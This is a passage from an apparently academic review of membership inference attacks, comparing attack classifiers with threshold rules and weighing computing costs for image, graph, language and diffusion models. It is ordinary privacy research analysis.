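Chen and colleagues left attack classifiers out of their comparison of auditors and attackers, and treated the two modes as identical for attacks with no settings to tune. But an attack classifier's usual cut-off of 0.5 is itself a threshold learned on shadow models, because the classifier learns to output more than 0.5 for score vectors that came more often from the shadow models' members than from non-members.

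The usual cut-off of 0.5 is also unsuitable when members are rare, because the attacker normally trains the classifier on equal numbers of members and non-members. On the Purchase-100X shopping records, Jayaraman and colleagues' version of the shadow attack flagged 99% of members and 49% of non-members at this cut-off. If a tenth of the tested records were members, only about 18% of the flagged records would be members. Raising the cut-off to 0.80 meant that the attack flagged only 1.2% of non-members but also only 3% of members, so about 22% of the flagged records would be members.

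Jayaraman and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.80 by aiming for a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% on a model they had trained themselves. Their other results imply that the same procedure gave an actual FPR of about 1.0% on news articles, 2.3% on hospital records and 35% on CIFAR-100. Aiming for 0.01% on CIFAR-100 still gave about 19%.

This may have happened because the classifier had partly memorised the shadow models' outputs and therefore separated members from non-members much better on the data used to set the cut-off than on the target. A loss threshold can't fail this way because the attacker computes the loss with a fixed formula and doesn't train a classifier. On the same CIFAR-100 models, a loss threshold set for an FPR of 1% gave an FPR of about 0.8%.

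## How much computing does each need?

Nearly all the computing in a membership inference attack goes into training extra models, so whether the attack ends in a classifier or a cut-off makes little difference to the total. An attacker who trains no extra models can test a set of records in under a minute, while the full version of LiRA, with 256 shadow models, can take a week on a graphics processor (GPU).

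### A formula for the cost

The total computing time is roughly

cost = k·T + A + n·q·t

where k is the number of extra models, T the time to train one of them, and A the time to train the attack classifier, which is zero for a threshold-based attack. The last term is for queries: n is the number of records to test, q the number of queries per record and t the time per query. Queries to the attacker's own models count too, so comparing a record's loss on the target with its loss on k shadow models takes k + 1 queries. If the attacker also queries 18 versions of each photo, as in LiRA, q becomes 18(k + 1).

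The attacker does some of this computing once and some of it repeatedly. In the table, targets are similar if they have the same architecture, training method and data source.

| Part of the cost | How often the attacker pays it |
|---|---|
| Shadow models trained without the tested records (offline) | Once for all records and all similar targets |
| Shadow models trained with and without the tested records (online) | Again for each new batch of records |
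| Attack classifier trained on shadow models' outputs | Once for all records and all similar targets |
| Models trained to copy the target | Again for each target |
| Second model in quantile regression | Again for each target |
| Queries | For each record |

The first record therefore takes far more computing than later ones. If the preparation takes ten hours and each record then takes one second, testing one record takes about ten hours. Testing 10,000 records takes less than 13 hours, or under five seconds each.

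### From 45 seconds to a week

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, timed each step for a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-100. Training one shadow model took about 41 minutes. One inference pass, which runs the records through one model, took about 45 seconds. Computing a simple membership score from the outputs took 0.2 seconds, and computing LiRA's scores with eight shadow models took 1.5 seconds. The table shows the formula's results for these times, with one version of each photo.

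| Attack | Extra models | Training time | Inference passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple score, threshold set on the target | 0 | None | 1 (45 seconds) | 45 seconds |
| Simple score, threshold set on a shadow model | 1 | 41 minutes | 2 (1.5 minutes) | 42.5 minutes |
| LiRA | 8 | 5.5 hours | 9 (7 minutes) | 5.6 hours |
| LiRA | 256 | 175 hours | 257 (3.2 hours) | 178 hours |

The first two rows use the same score, but the second takes more than 50 times as much computing because the attacker trains a model to find the threshold. The simplified shadow attack of Salem and colleagues would need about as much computing as the second row, plus the time to train one attack classifier. Queries are a small part of every total that includes training. They would matter more if the attacker queried 18 versions of each photo, which would raise the 3.2 hours in the last row to about 57.

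These hours depend heavily on the hardware and the code. In *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, training 128 shadow models of the same architecture, also for CIFAR-100, took 30.7 hours, or about 14 minutes each instead of 41. Comparing ratios within one paper is therefore more reliable than comparing hours across papers. An attacker with more GPUs can finish sooner, because the shadow models don't depend on each other. Eight GPUs would reduce the 175 hours of training to 22, although the total computing would be the same.

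### The number of models matters more than the final rule

Wang and colleagues measured how many minutes four of their attacks took on one type of GPU, with a ResNet-56 as the target. The reference attack is Ye and colleagues' per-record threshold attack. Difficulty calibration, from Watson and colleagues, subtracts a record's loss on one shadow model from its loss on the target. The last two columns show the share of members that a single run of each attack found at an FPR of 0.1%.

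| Attack | Final rule | Shadow models | GPU minutes | Found on CIFAR-10 | Found on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Threshold | 20 | 580 | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| Reference attack | Threshold | 20 | 540 | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Loss trajectory | Attack classifier | 1, plus two distilled models | 17 | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Difficulty calibration | Threshold | 1 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The attacks that need the most and the least computing are both threshold-based. The loss-trajectory attack trains a classifier, yet it took 3% of LiRA's time and found slightly more members on CIFAR-100. LiRA might have done better with more shadow models, but it would have taken even longer.

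The number of models can't explain the whole difference. The 20 shadow models took 540 minutes, or 27 minutes each, while the calibration attack trained and queried its only shadow model in five minutes. Wang and colleagues don't explain this gap, which may be due to different code. Even at five minutes each, 20 shadow models would take 100 minutes, about six times as long as the whole loss-trajectory attack.

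Attacks can also share models. Wang and colleagues used the same 20 shadow models for LiRA and the reference attack, so running both took little more computing than running one. Together, the two attacks found about twice as many members as either did alone. Any attack that trains a shadow model can add difficulty calibration with almost no extra computing. Repeating attacks with new random seeds takes more. On CIFAR-10, three runs of all four attacks took about 1,700 minutes and found 5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Six runs took about 3,500 minutes and in some combinations did no better.

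### Using fewer shadow models

RMIA needs less computing because it uses each shadow model more effectively. In Zarifzadeh and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, offline RMIA with four shadow models found about 60% as many members as it did with 127, at an FPR of 0.01%. At 41 minutes per model, training four would take 2.7 hours, compared with 87 hours for 127.

RMIA needs more computing than LiRA after training because it compares each record with many population records. In a test on handwritten digits in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, this inference phase took 55 minutes for RMIA and 5 minutes for LiRA. Training took over eight hours for each because RMIA, like LiRA, used many shadow models in that test. Canary, a variant of LiRA that searches for more revealing queries, took longer for inference (13.9 hours) than for training (8.6 hours).

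### Copying the target

Ordinary shadow models vary, so the attacker needs many of them. Models trained to copy the target's outputs vary less, so ten may be enough. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* compares ten such models with 256 ordinary ones, using a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-100 and a single A100 GPU. It doesn't time the plain loss threshold.

| Attack | Hours | Members found at 0.1% FPR | Accuracy |
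|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss threshold | Not timed | 0.0% | 75.1% |
| Offline LiRA | 284.6 | 2.7% | 67.4% |
| Offline RMIA | 156.5 | 3.6% | 72.8% |
| Offline imitation | 13.4 | 7.3% | 79.5% |
| Online LiRA | 287.9 | 18.0% | 81.4% |
| Online imitation | 14.1 | 19.8% | 82.9% |

Imitation reduced computing by 95% in both settings and found more members. Offline LiRA took 285 hours and was less accurate than a threshold attack that needs no extra models, though it did find some members at the low FPR.

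The saving comes entirely from training fewer models. Each copy took about 80 minutes to train, compared with 67 for an ordinary shadow model, because the attacker trains it for 120 epochs instead of 100. To check that copying itself was useful, the researchers replaced the copies with ordinary shadow models in their offline attack on CIFAR-10, and the share of members found at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 3.4% to 1.5%.

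However, an attacker would need ten new copies for each target, while the same 256 offline shadow models could be used against every similar target. At these speeds, copying takes less computing for up to about 21 targets. An auditor who checks many versions of one model might therefore save less than 95% of the computing, or none.

More computing still helps both methods. On handwritten digits, imitation had its largest advantage with less than three hours of training, while LiRA kept improving up to 256 models. With many copies, fitting normal distributions to their outputs, as LiRA does, gave better results than using only the averages.

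According to the same paper, later studies commonly run LiRA with 64 or 128 shadow models because training 256 takes too long. A new attack may then appear stronger than LiRA partly because LiRA was run with too few shadow models.

### Shadow models that share parts

*Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* keeps the large number of shadow models but trains them together. The researchers first tried a simpler method, copying each trained shadow model and randomly deleting some of the copy's weights. This doubled the number of models with little extra computing but improved the attack only marginally at best. The copies reflected the same training data as the originals, so they added little new information, and some no longer behaved like the target model.

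The final method builds one large network, called a pool. For ResNet-18, the pool has four layers, each with four interchangeable blocks. A path that uses one block from each layer works as a complete shadow model, so the pool contains 4⁴ = 256 possible models. The attacker uses 64 of them. Each block belongs to many paths, so training one path also partly trains others.

Three additions make the paths more like separate models:

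- The attacker randomly assigns training records to paths and keeps the assignment fixed, so that each path has its own members and non-members.
- Two penalties during training push the paths towards different outputs and the blocks within a layer towards different features.
- After the joint training, the attacker trains each chosen path a little more on about a tenth of the data, because a path has seen fewer records than an ordinary shadow model.

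The table compares four such pools with separately trained shadow models, on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100.

| Attack | Hours, separate models | Hours, four pools | AUC, separate and pooled | Members found at 1% FPR, separate and pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline LiRA | 15.4 | 1.6 | 0.81, 0.84 | 36%, 37% |
| Online LiRA | 30.7 | 3.9 | 0.95, 0.94 | 55%, 53% |
| Offline RMIA | 7.5 | 1.8 | 0.94, 0.93 | 53%, 52% |
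| Online RMIA | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.94, 0.93 | 53%, 53% |

The pools saved 75% to 90% of the time and changed the results very little. The largest loss in the LiRA tests was on another architecture, VGG16, where online LiRA found 31% of members instead of 36%. Pools can also improve an attack when training time is fixed. With about one hour of training, online LiRA found 34% of CIFAR-100 members using four separate shadow models and 42% using one pool.

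However, an FPR of 1% is lenient. RMIA's results at 0.1% were also close, but the researchers didn't test the much lower rates at which small errors in the shadow models matter most. The attacker must also redesign the target's architecture as a pool, and training this larger network takes plenty of auxiliary data because it has more parameters.

### Many queries instead of training

An attacker can avoid training any models, including shadow models, and instead collect more information from the target. In *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, the attacker changes a record step by step until the target misclassifies it, then uses the number of steps as the membership score. Members usually need more steps than non-members. The attacker still needs a threshold for the number of steps.

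This method took 0.71 seconds per record on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, while training one shadow model took about 30 minutes. An attacker could test about 2,500 records in the time it takes to train one shadow model. LiRA with 256 shadow models would be faster only for more than about 650,000 records, ignoring the time for LiRA's own queries. An attacker with access to the target's parameters can calculate which changes will work best, and this took only 0.03 seconds per record on a different network. When the target returned only a class label, each record took 3.8 seconds.

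Counting steps can take hundreds of queries per record, while modified entropy needs one, and the extra queries didn't always improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, counting steps was right 68.4% of the time for the ResNet, compared with 66.2% for modified entropy, and 69.0% of the time for a DenseNet, compared with 64.2%. On CIFAR-100, it was 1.8 points less accurate than modified entropy for the ResNet. The researchers compared their attack only with others that train no models, so the results don't show how much accuracy an attacker gives up by using it instead of LiRA or RMIA.

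Computing time also doesn't fully reflect the difficulty of querying someone else's model. The owner may charge for each query, limit the number of queries or notice the unusual pattern. Merlin has this problem to a lesser degree, since it queries 100 noisy copies of each record.

Sun and colleagues also save computing, by not classifying individual records. Their method, SMI, checks whether a developer has removed a group of records from a model. It compares the model's internal features for that group with those for known members and non-members, and estimates what share of the group looks like non-members. After one inference pass, the estimate takes less than a second, or 4.3 seconds for a more accurate version.

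The test used a model retrained without 5% of CIFAR-100, so all the removed records were non-members and the correct estimate was 100%. The more accurate version of the method estimated 90%, while LiRA with 16 shadow models labelled 87% of the removed records as non-members. The estimate needs about 200 records to become stable, and an attacker can't use it to find out whether a particular person was in the training data.

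### Do expensive attacks count as a real threat?

In their 2026 review, Jebreel and colleagues rated how much computing 13 attacks need. They based the ratings on the number of extra models, the complexity of the final rule and the number of queries per record, and didn't measure computing time. An attack with two or more extra models is rated high, whatever their size. An attack with one extra model is rated moderate, unless its final rule is very complex or it needs a great many queries.

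| Rating | Threshold-based attacks | Training-based attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Yeom and colleagues; Salem and colleagues (random inputs) | None |
| Moderate | Jayaraman and colleagues; Song and Mittal; Watson and colleagues | None |
| High | Sablayrolles and colleagues; Long and colleagues; Ye and colleagues; LiRA; quantile regression; RMIA | Shokri and colleagues; loss trajectory |

The review rates the computing needs of eight of the 13 attacks as high, and six of those eight make their final decision with a threshold. The two attacks rated low use one simple threshold for all records. No training-based attack is rated low or moderate, but the review doesn't separately rate the simplified shadow attack of Salem and colleagues. That attack would probably be moderate because it uses one shadow model and one small classifier.

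The ratings are coarse, since the loss-trajectory attack and LiRA are both rated high although Wang and colleagues needed 17 minutes for the first and 580 for the second. RMIA's rating also seems too high for an attacker who tests many records. Its query rating is high because it uses a large set of population records, but the attacker can query these once and reuse the results for every tested record. With 2,500 population records and 10,000 records to test, that adds one query for every four tested records. RMIA with a single shadow model would then be closer to moderate.

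Cost is one of five conditions that Jebreel and colleagues set for a genuine privacy threat:

- The attack could reveal something sensitive, given what the training data contain and what the attacker plausibly knows.
- The target's train-test gap is at most 10 percentage points.
- The target's test accuracy is within 5% of the best known result.
- The attack's precision is at least 95% when a tenth of the tested records are members.
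- The attack is affordable.

No attack met all of the last four conditions on any dataset. Of the 37 attack-dataset pairings with enough information about the train-test gap, only 10 had a small enough gap. Only 12 of 50 pairings had an accurate enough target model. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that defences such as differential privacy, which adds noise to limit each record's influence, often sacrifice accuracy without good reason.

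The cost condition hardly affects this conclusion. Only one pairing failed on cost alone, an attack by Long and colleagues on handwritten digits, which needed 50 extra models and identified a single member. The conditions on the target matter much more, and whether they are met depends on which models researchers chose to attack. A pairing that fails them was tested unrealistically, but the attack might still work on a better model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* supports doubts that LiRA would. The paper's most accurate CIFAR-10 target met the accuracy condition, and LiRA's precision on it was well below 95%.

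Jebreel and colleagues' argument about sensitive information is less convincing. They reason that an attacker cannot infer anyone's sensitive attributes with certainty if the training data cover only part of a population, because other people may match what the attacker knows. If the data cover everyone, they argue, membership is no secret. But in the medicine-dosing example, membership alone reveals the diagnosis, even though the training data omit many other patients with the disease. Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing membership in such a dataset can violate privacy.

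### Should an attack have to cost less than the target?

Jebreel and colleagues call an attack disproportionate if it takes at least as much computing as training the target model. They don't apply this strictly, since they rate the computing needed to train one extra model of the target's complexity as moderate and acceptable. In practice, the rule excludes attacks that train two or more extra models.

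They base the condition on the European Union's data protection law, which covers the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. This depends on the attacker's resources, and the computing used to train the target is a poor guide to those when the target is small. Training eight shadow models for the ResNet-18 above takes less than six hours on one GPU. Under the rule, this is disproportionate because the target took only 41 minutes to train, yet many people could run a single computer overnight. A small model trained on data from a few thousand patients may also hold more sensitive information than a large one trained on public photographs.

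Someone who wants to know which of 10,000 people were in a clinic's training data can use the same offline shadow models for all of them, so even 175 hours of training is about one minute of computing per person. A comparison of training times also leaves out the money the developer spent collecting and labelling the data, although the attacker needs suitable auxiliary data as well.

The rule makes more sense for very large targets, where training even one shadow model would cost more than most outsiders could spend. It also suits developers budgeting an audit of their own models. Training twenty shadow models takes about 20 times as much computing as training the target once, which is much more practical when the target trains in 41 minutes than when it takes a month.

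## What if the model hides its scores or is too large to imitate?

Most membership inference attacks need the target's score vector, and the strongest ones also need models trained like the target. But an online service may return only a label such as "cat", without probabilities, image generators don't produce a score vector, and few attackers could train even one copy of a large language model. Attackers have found substitutes in each case, which they usually compare with a threshold. Attack classifiers do well where labelled examples are easy to get or the attacker already knows some of the members.

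### When the target returns only a label

The correctness rule works without scores, but it can't separate members from non-members that the target also classifies correctly. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) proposed two attacks that can.

Their **transfer attack** copies the target:

1. The attacker sends auxiliary records to the target and replaces their labels with the target's answers.
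2. The attacker trains a shadow model on the relabelled records.
3. The attacker computes the tested record's loss on the shadow model, using the true class, and calls the record a member if the loss is below a threshold.

The target's members tend to have a lower loss on the shadow model than non-members do, even though the shadow model never trains on the tested record. The shadow model probably learns some of what the target memorised from the target's answers. For example, a target that has memorised an unusual fox photo may also label similar photos "fox", and a shadow model trained on those labels would be more confident that the original shows a fox.

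The **boundary attack** needs no auxiliary data or shadow model. The attacker changes the record until the target's predicted label flips, then searches for the smallest change that flips it. The size of that change is the membership score. Members usually need larger changes, because training pushes the model's decision boundary away from them. A record that the target already misclassifies scores zero, so the attack includes the correctness rule.

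Like Salem and colleagues, Li and Zhang used random inputs to set the threshold. They measured the same distance for 100 images of random pixels. A wide range of thresholds taken from these distances worked about equally well.

The table compares the AUC of these attacks with that of Salem and colleagues' attack classifier, which receives the scores. It also shows the results with MemGuard, the defence that adds noise to the scores.

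| Attack | Target's output used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with MemGuard | Faces | Faces with MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack classifier | Scores | 0.866 | 0.515 | 0.755 | 0.513 |
| Correctness rule | Label | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Transfer attack | Label | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| Boundary attack | Label | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

MemGuard has no effect on the label-only attacks because it never changes the predicted class.

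The boundary attack did better than the classifier even without the defence. Scores still reveal at least as much as labels, because anyone who receives the scores also knows the label and could run the boundary attack too. The classifier, however, learned from misleading examples. Li and Zhang trained its shadow model on 23,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of the auxiliary data, while the target had trained on only 1,500, so the shadow model overfitted much less than the target.

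The small training set also made the target easy to attack. The correctness rule's AUC implies a train-test gap of about 41 percentage points. However, *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) also found that a boundary attack did at least as well as attacks on the score vector. For data other than images, the attacker adds random noise to a record many times and measures how often the label stays correct. With 10,000 queries, this attack was at most 4 points less accurate than attacks that used the scores.

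### Data and queries

A label-only attacker needs either plenty of auxiliary data for the transfer attack or permission to send many queries for the boundary attack.

| Attack | Auxiliary data | Shadow model | Queries to prepare | Queries per tested record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack classifier with scores | Yes | Yes | None | 1 |
| Transfer attack | Yes | Yes | One per auxiliary record | None |
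| Boundary attack | No | No | A boundary search for each random image | Hundreds to thousands |

For the transfer attack on CIFAR-10, Li and Zhang used the target model to relabel 46,000 images, after which the attacker could test any number of records without querying it again. They allowed the boundary attack up to 15,000 queries per record, though its AUC hardly improved after 2,500. At 2,500 queries per record, testing 19 records takes more queries than the whole transfer attack, and setting the threshold with 100 random images would take another 250,000.

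Li and Zhang argue that limiting queries would be a poor defence, because the boundary attack reached an AUC of 0.823 on CIFAR-10 with only 131 queries per record. But the correctness rule reached 0.815 on the same target with a single query, so a strict limit would have removed most of the boundary attack's advantage over that rule. The transfer attack reached 0.94 on this target, but the target had trained on only 100 images and the attacker held 460 times as many.

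With little auxiliary data, the transfer attack has almost no advantage over the correctness rule. When Li and Zhang had only 1,417 auxiliary images of faces, the attack's AUC was 0.001 higher. The shadow model's architecture mattered less, and shadow models with about a quarter as many parameters as the target could still support a strong attack.

Later attacks need far fewer queries. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) uses one query per record, compared with about 6,000 for earlier label-only attacks. The attacker uses their own models to work out how to change the record so that a classifier is likely to mislabel it, then sends only the changed version to the target. If the target still gives the right label, the attacker calls the record a member. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, OSLO found at least 7 times as many members as earlier label-only attacks at an FPR of 1%, and at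 least 22 times as many at 0.1%. *You Only Query Once* also describes an attack that needs a single, carefully chosen query.

*LoMime* (2026) reports that an attacker can copy the target model with about as many queries as earlier attacks would need to test 1% of the training records. On shopping, location and hospital records, the accuracy of attacking the copy was within one percentage point of the accuracy of attacking the target.

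### A label-only attack on graph classifiers

*Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Dai and Lu, 2025) applies the noise method to models that classify whole graphs. The attacker makes 1,000 copies of a graph and raises or lowers the non-zero features of each copy's nodes by small random amounts. The membership score is the share of copies that the target classifies correctly, or zero if it misclassifies the original graph.

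The attacker trains a shadow model to choose the threshold and the amount of noise. If the noise is too weak, almost every label stays the same and the attack is no better than the correctness rule, but if it is too strong, the target misclassifies both members and non-members. On a set of enzymes, noise at 1.5 times the initial range separated the two groups well, while 15 times was far too strong.

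Dai and Lu tested four types of graph network on three protein datasets. The attack was more accurate than the correctness rule on all 12 models, by 1.3 to 8.5 percentage points. Its highest accuracy was 82.5%, on a GraphSAGE network trained on the enzymes dataset, where the correctness rule reached 74.0%.

Dai and Lu also compared the label-only attack's AUC with those of two threshold attacks that use the target's probabilities. The label-only attack beat the cross-entropy attack of Wu and colleagues on 11 of the 12 models, but beat modified entropy on only five. Dai and Lu seem to have computed cross-entropy as Wu and colleagues did, on the assumption that the target's prediction is correct, which probably explains the first result. On one two-class model, the cross-entropy attack's AUC was only 0.516, while the correctness rule was right 65.6% of the time. A loss computed with the true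 class should do at least about as well as that rule. Modified entropy uses the true class, so it is the fairer comparison, and the label-only attack was about level with it on most models.

Most of this success comes from the target model's mistakes, as it does for threshold attacks against MemGuard. The few extra points require 1,000 queries per graph, although Dai and Lu found that the attack still worked to some extent with ten or fewer.

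### Threshold scores for language models

For a language model, the loss on a text is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Attackers have proposed many variations on this score.

| Score | What the attacker computes | Sign of a member |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average of −log p over all tokens | Low |
| Reference loss | Loss on the target minus loss on another language model | Low |
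| Zlib | Loss divided by the size of the text after compression | Low |
| Lowercase | Change in loss when all letters become lowercase | Large rise |
| Min-K% | Average log p over the K% least likely tokens | High |
| Min-K%++ | Min-K%, after standardising each token's log p | High |

Min-K% scores a text using only its least probable tokens. Suppose a text has ten tokens, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.8 and a rare surname 0.01. The average loss is 0.66. If training on the text raises the surname's probability to 0.2 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average loss falls to 0.36. With K set to 10, the attacker looks only at the surname, whose log probability rises from −4.6 to −1.6. This change is much easier to see because it isn't averaged with the nine predictable tokens.

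But a text with no rare words gets a high Min-K% score whether or not the model trained on it. Min-K%++ partly corrects for this by comparing each token with the alternatives at the same position:

z = (log p − μ) / σ

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probabilities of all possible next tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. The attacker then averages the lowest K% of the z values. The reference loss, as *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) defines it, uses the same subtraction as difficulty calibration to correct for difficulty.

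Some studies reported AUCs of around 0.8 for scores like these, but they took members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. Because the two groups come from different periods, an attacker can succeed just by recognising newer topics and names.

The scores are much weaker when members and non-members come from the same source. In two tests of fine-tuned models in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the loss, zlib, lowercase, Min-K% and Min-K%++ scores had AUCs between 0.553 and 0.593. A classifier that used only the words in each text, and not the model, had AUCs of 0.493 and 0.500, so the words alone were almost no help in identifying members.

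Newer scores weren't reliably better than the loss. Min-K%++ beat it by 0.007 in one of these tests and by 0.030 in the other. But it did worse than the loss on all 28 combinations of fine-tuned transformer and dataset that Ilić and colleagues tested, with an average AUC of 0.585 compared with 0.622 for the loss.

### What 128 reference models can find

These scores might do poorly because they are crude, or because large language models leak little information about individual texts. Calibrated attacks could show which explanation is right, but training even one shadow model, which language-model researchers usually call a reference model, can cost more than a research group can afford.

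In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) nevertheless trained more than 4,000 models with GPT-2 architectures and between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. For each attack, they took a pool of texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, and trained each model on a random half of it, so members and non-members came from the same source. The largest pool held 100 million texts.

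The researchers first varied the number of reference models while attacking a model with 140 million parameters. Using eight instead of one raised LiRA's AUC by 13.3%, and using 64 raised it by another 7.6%. Doubling the number from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%, so they used 128 from then on. They chose LiRA over RMIA because LiRA worked better on these models.

Next, they trained models of different sizes in a realistic way, with one pass through the data and about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

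| Target's parameters | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack clearly beat guessing but never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly the same result at every model size and could not fully explain the differences. They suggest that small variations between training runs may matter, and that another rule for choosing the amount of training data might give steadier results. Because the results vary irregularly with size, the table is a poor basis for predicting how exposed a much larger model would be.

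Training repeatedly on the same texts made membership much easier to detect. The researchers trained one 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset and another with the same architecture for two passes over half of it, so both processed the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. This fits the explanation in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) that larger datasets and fewer passes leave a weaker trace of each record. Some recent attacks therefore combine evidence from a whole dataset instead of judging each text separately.

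Texts that came late in training were generally easier to identify, though their length also mattered. LiRA's success on a text was unrelated to whether the model could be made to reproduce it. A developer who tests only for copied passages could therefore miss texts that an attacker can identify as training data.

If LiRA with 128 reference models stays below 0.7, a threshold score that needs little compute is unlikely to do much better on a model trained in the same way. Results on pretraining data are therefore weak partly because the scores are crude and partly because one pass through a huge dataset leaves little to detect.

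### Do attack classifiers beat thresholds on text?

Fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace because developers often train on a small dataset several times. It also takes little enough compute that an attacker can fine-tune models to produce labelled examples. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned public models for three passes on 10,000 texts each, and kept another 10,000 texts from the same collection as non-members. The whole project, including 70 fine-tuning runs, took about 30 hours on one H200 GPU.

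The attack classifier had a higher AUC than EZ-MIA, the best threshold score tested, on 23 of the 28 combinations of new transformer and dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) introduced EZ-MIA as a way to avoid the computation that shadow models require. The classifier's AUC was only slightly higher on average, but it found many more members at low FPRs. The table shows the share of members found at an FPR of 1%, averaged over seven models.

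| Texts | EZ-MIA | Attack classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Short news items (AG News) | 22% | 27% |
| Wikipedia articles | 3% | 36% |
| Longer news articles (XSum) | 53% | 72% |
| Computer code | 13% | 15% |
| Average | 23% | 37% |

More than half of the classifier's average lead comes from Wikipedia, where EZ-MIA almost failed at this FPR. Without Wikipedia, the classifier averages 38% and EZ-MIA 30%. The classifier had trained only on ordinary text, so even its small lead on code is encouraging.

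A trained classifier can therefore beat thresholds on text when members and non-members come from the same source. However, the evidence covers only fine-tuning, as Ilić and colleagues did not test whether a classifier could detect pretraining data. The attacker needs the model from before fine-tuning and the target's raw scores for every possible next token. Closed services rarely provide those scores. The classifier also did worse on Wikipedia articles with some larger models, such as Llama-2-7B (AUC 0.781). Those models had probably seen the articles in pretraining, so fine-tuning changed their predictions less.

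With a chatbot that returns only text, an attacker can't see token probabilities or imitate the model. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) proposes PETAL, an attack that estimates the probabilities from the generated text. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) explains that PETAL relies on a correlation between closeness in meaning and probability. If the token the model chooses is close in meaning to the actual token in the text being tested, the model probably gave the actual token a high probability. In PETAL's tests, earlier label-only attacks mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

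### Image generators: one measurement, two final rules

A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The developer adds noise to a photo and trains a neural network to predict that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise, and it tends to be smaller for photos in the training set.

What the attacker can measure depends on their access. *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing* (2026) distinguishes three levels:

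- **Black-box:** the attacker sees only finished images.
- **Grey-box:** the attacker also sees the noise predictions and the intermediate images.
- **White-box:** the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients.

A diffusion model's finished images reveal little about which images it was trained on. *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (Duan, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested three earlier attacks that rely on finished images against a model trained on half of CIFAR-10. Their accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 53.2%.

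Duan and colleagues then developed SecMI, which needs grey-box access. The attacker uses the network's own predictions to add noise to the photo up to step 100 of 1,000, then goes one step further and one step back, and compares the result with the image at step 100. The difference is usually smaller for members, since the network predicts their noise more accurately. One test takes 12 queries, ten to reach step 100 in jumps of ten steps and two for the step forward and the step back.

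The researchers used this measurement to decide membership in two ways. In the threshold version, the attacker adds up the squared differences over the whole image and calls the photo a member if the total is small enough. In the neural network version, a ResNet-18 takes the difference at every pixel and learns to tell members from non-members. Each pair below gives the threshold's result first and the neural network's second.

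| Dataset | Accuracy | AUC | Members found at 1% FPR | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.1%, 88.8% | 0.881, 0.951 | 9.1%, 38.0% | 0.7%, 7.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.8%, 87.2% | 0.868, 0.940 | 9.3%, 30.2% | 0.5%, 5.1% |
| STL10 | 80.9%, 89.2% | 0.881, 0.950 | 10.9%, 26.7% | 0.7%, 3.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 82.1%, 90.3% | 0.894, 0.956 | 12.7%, 29.8% | 0.7%, 3.5% |

The network was 7 to 8 points more accurate on every dataset. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 5 to 12 times as many members.

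The two versions differ in more than the final rule. The threshold attacker reduces thousands of pixel differences to one total, while the network can learn which patterns of error indicate membership. The network also trained on 20% of the target's real members and 20% of the non-members, which is 5,000 photos of each on CIFAR-10. An auditor has such labels, but an outsider would normally have to train another diffusion model, called a shadow model, to get them. The comparison shows how much a classifier can gain from detailed measurements and good labels, but not how well it would perform with labels from a shadow model.

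Duan and colleagues also tested the threshold version on Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and reported an AUC of about 0.70. They took the members from LAION, a large collection of web images, and the non-members from COCO, a separate set of photos. As with texts split by date, the attack may have detected the difference between the collections rather than membership.

Their tests on fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion also showed that the caption can affect how well the attack works. On COCO photos, the AUC was 0.875 with the original captions and 0.720 without captions. Using captions written by another model recovered most of the difference, raising the AUC to 0.820.

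### Diffusion attacks since SecMI

Later threshold attacks have caught up with SecMI's neural network on some measures. Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, began by working out what an ideal noise-predicting network would compute if it had learned a finite training set perfectly. For any noisy input, it would reconstruct a weighted average of the training photos, with the greatest weight on those closest to the input. The expected squared error of this reconstruction has two parts:

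M = σ²B² + V

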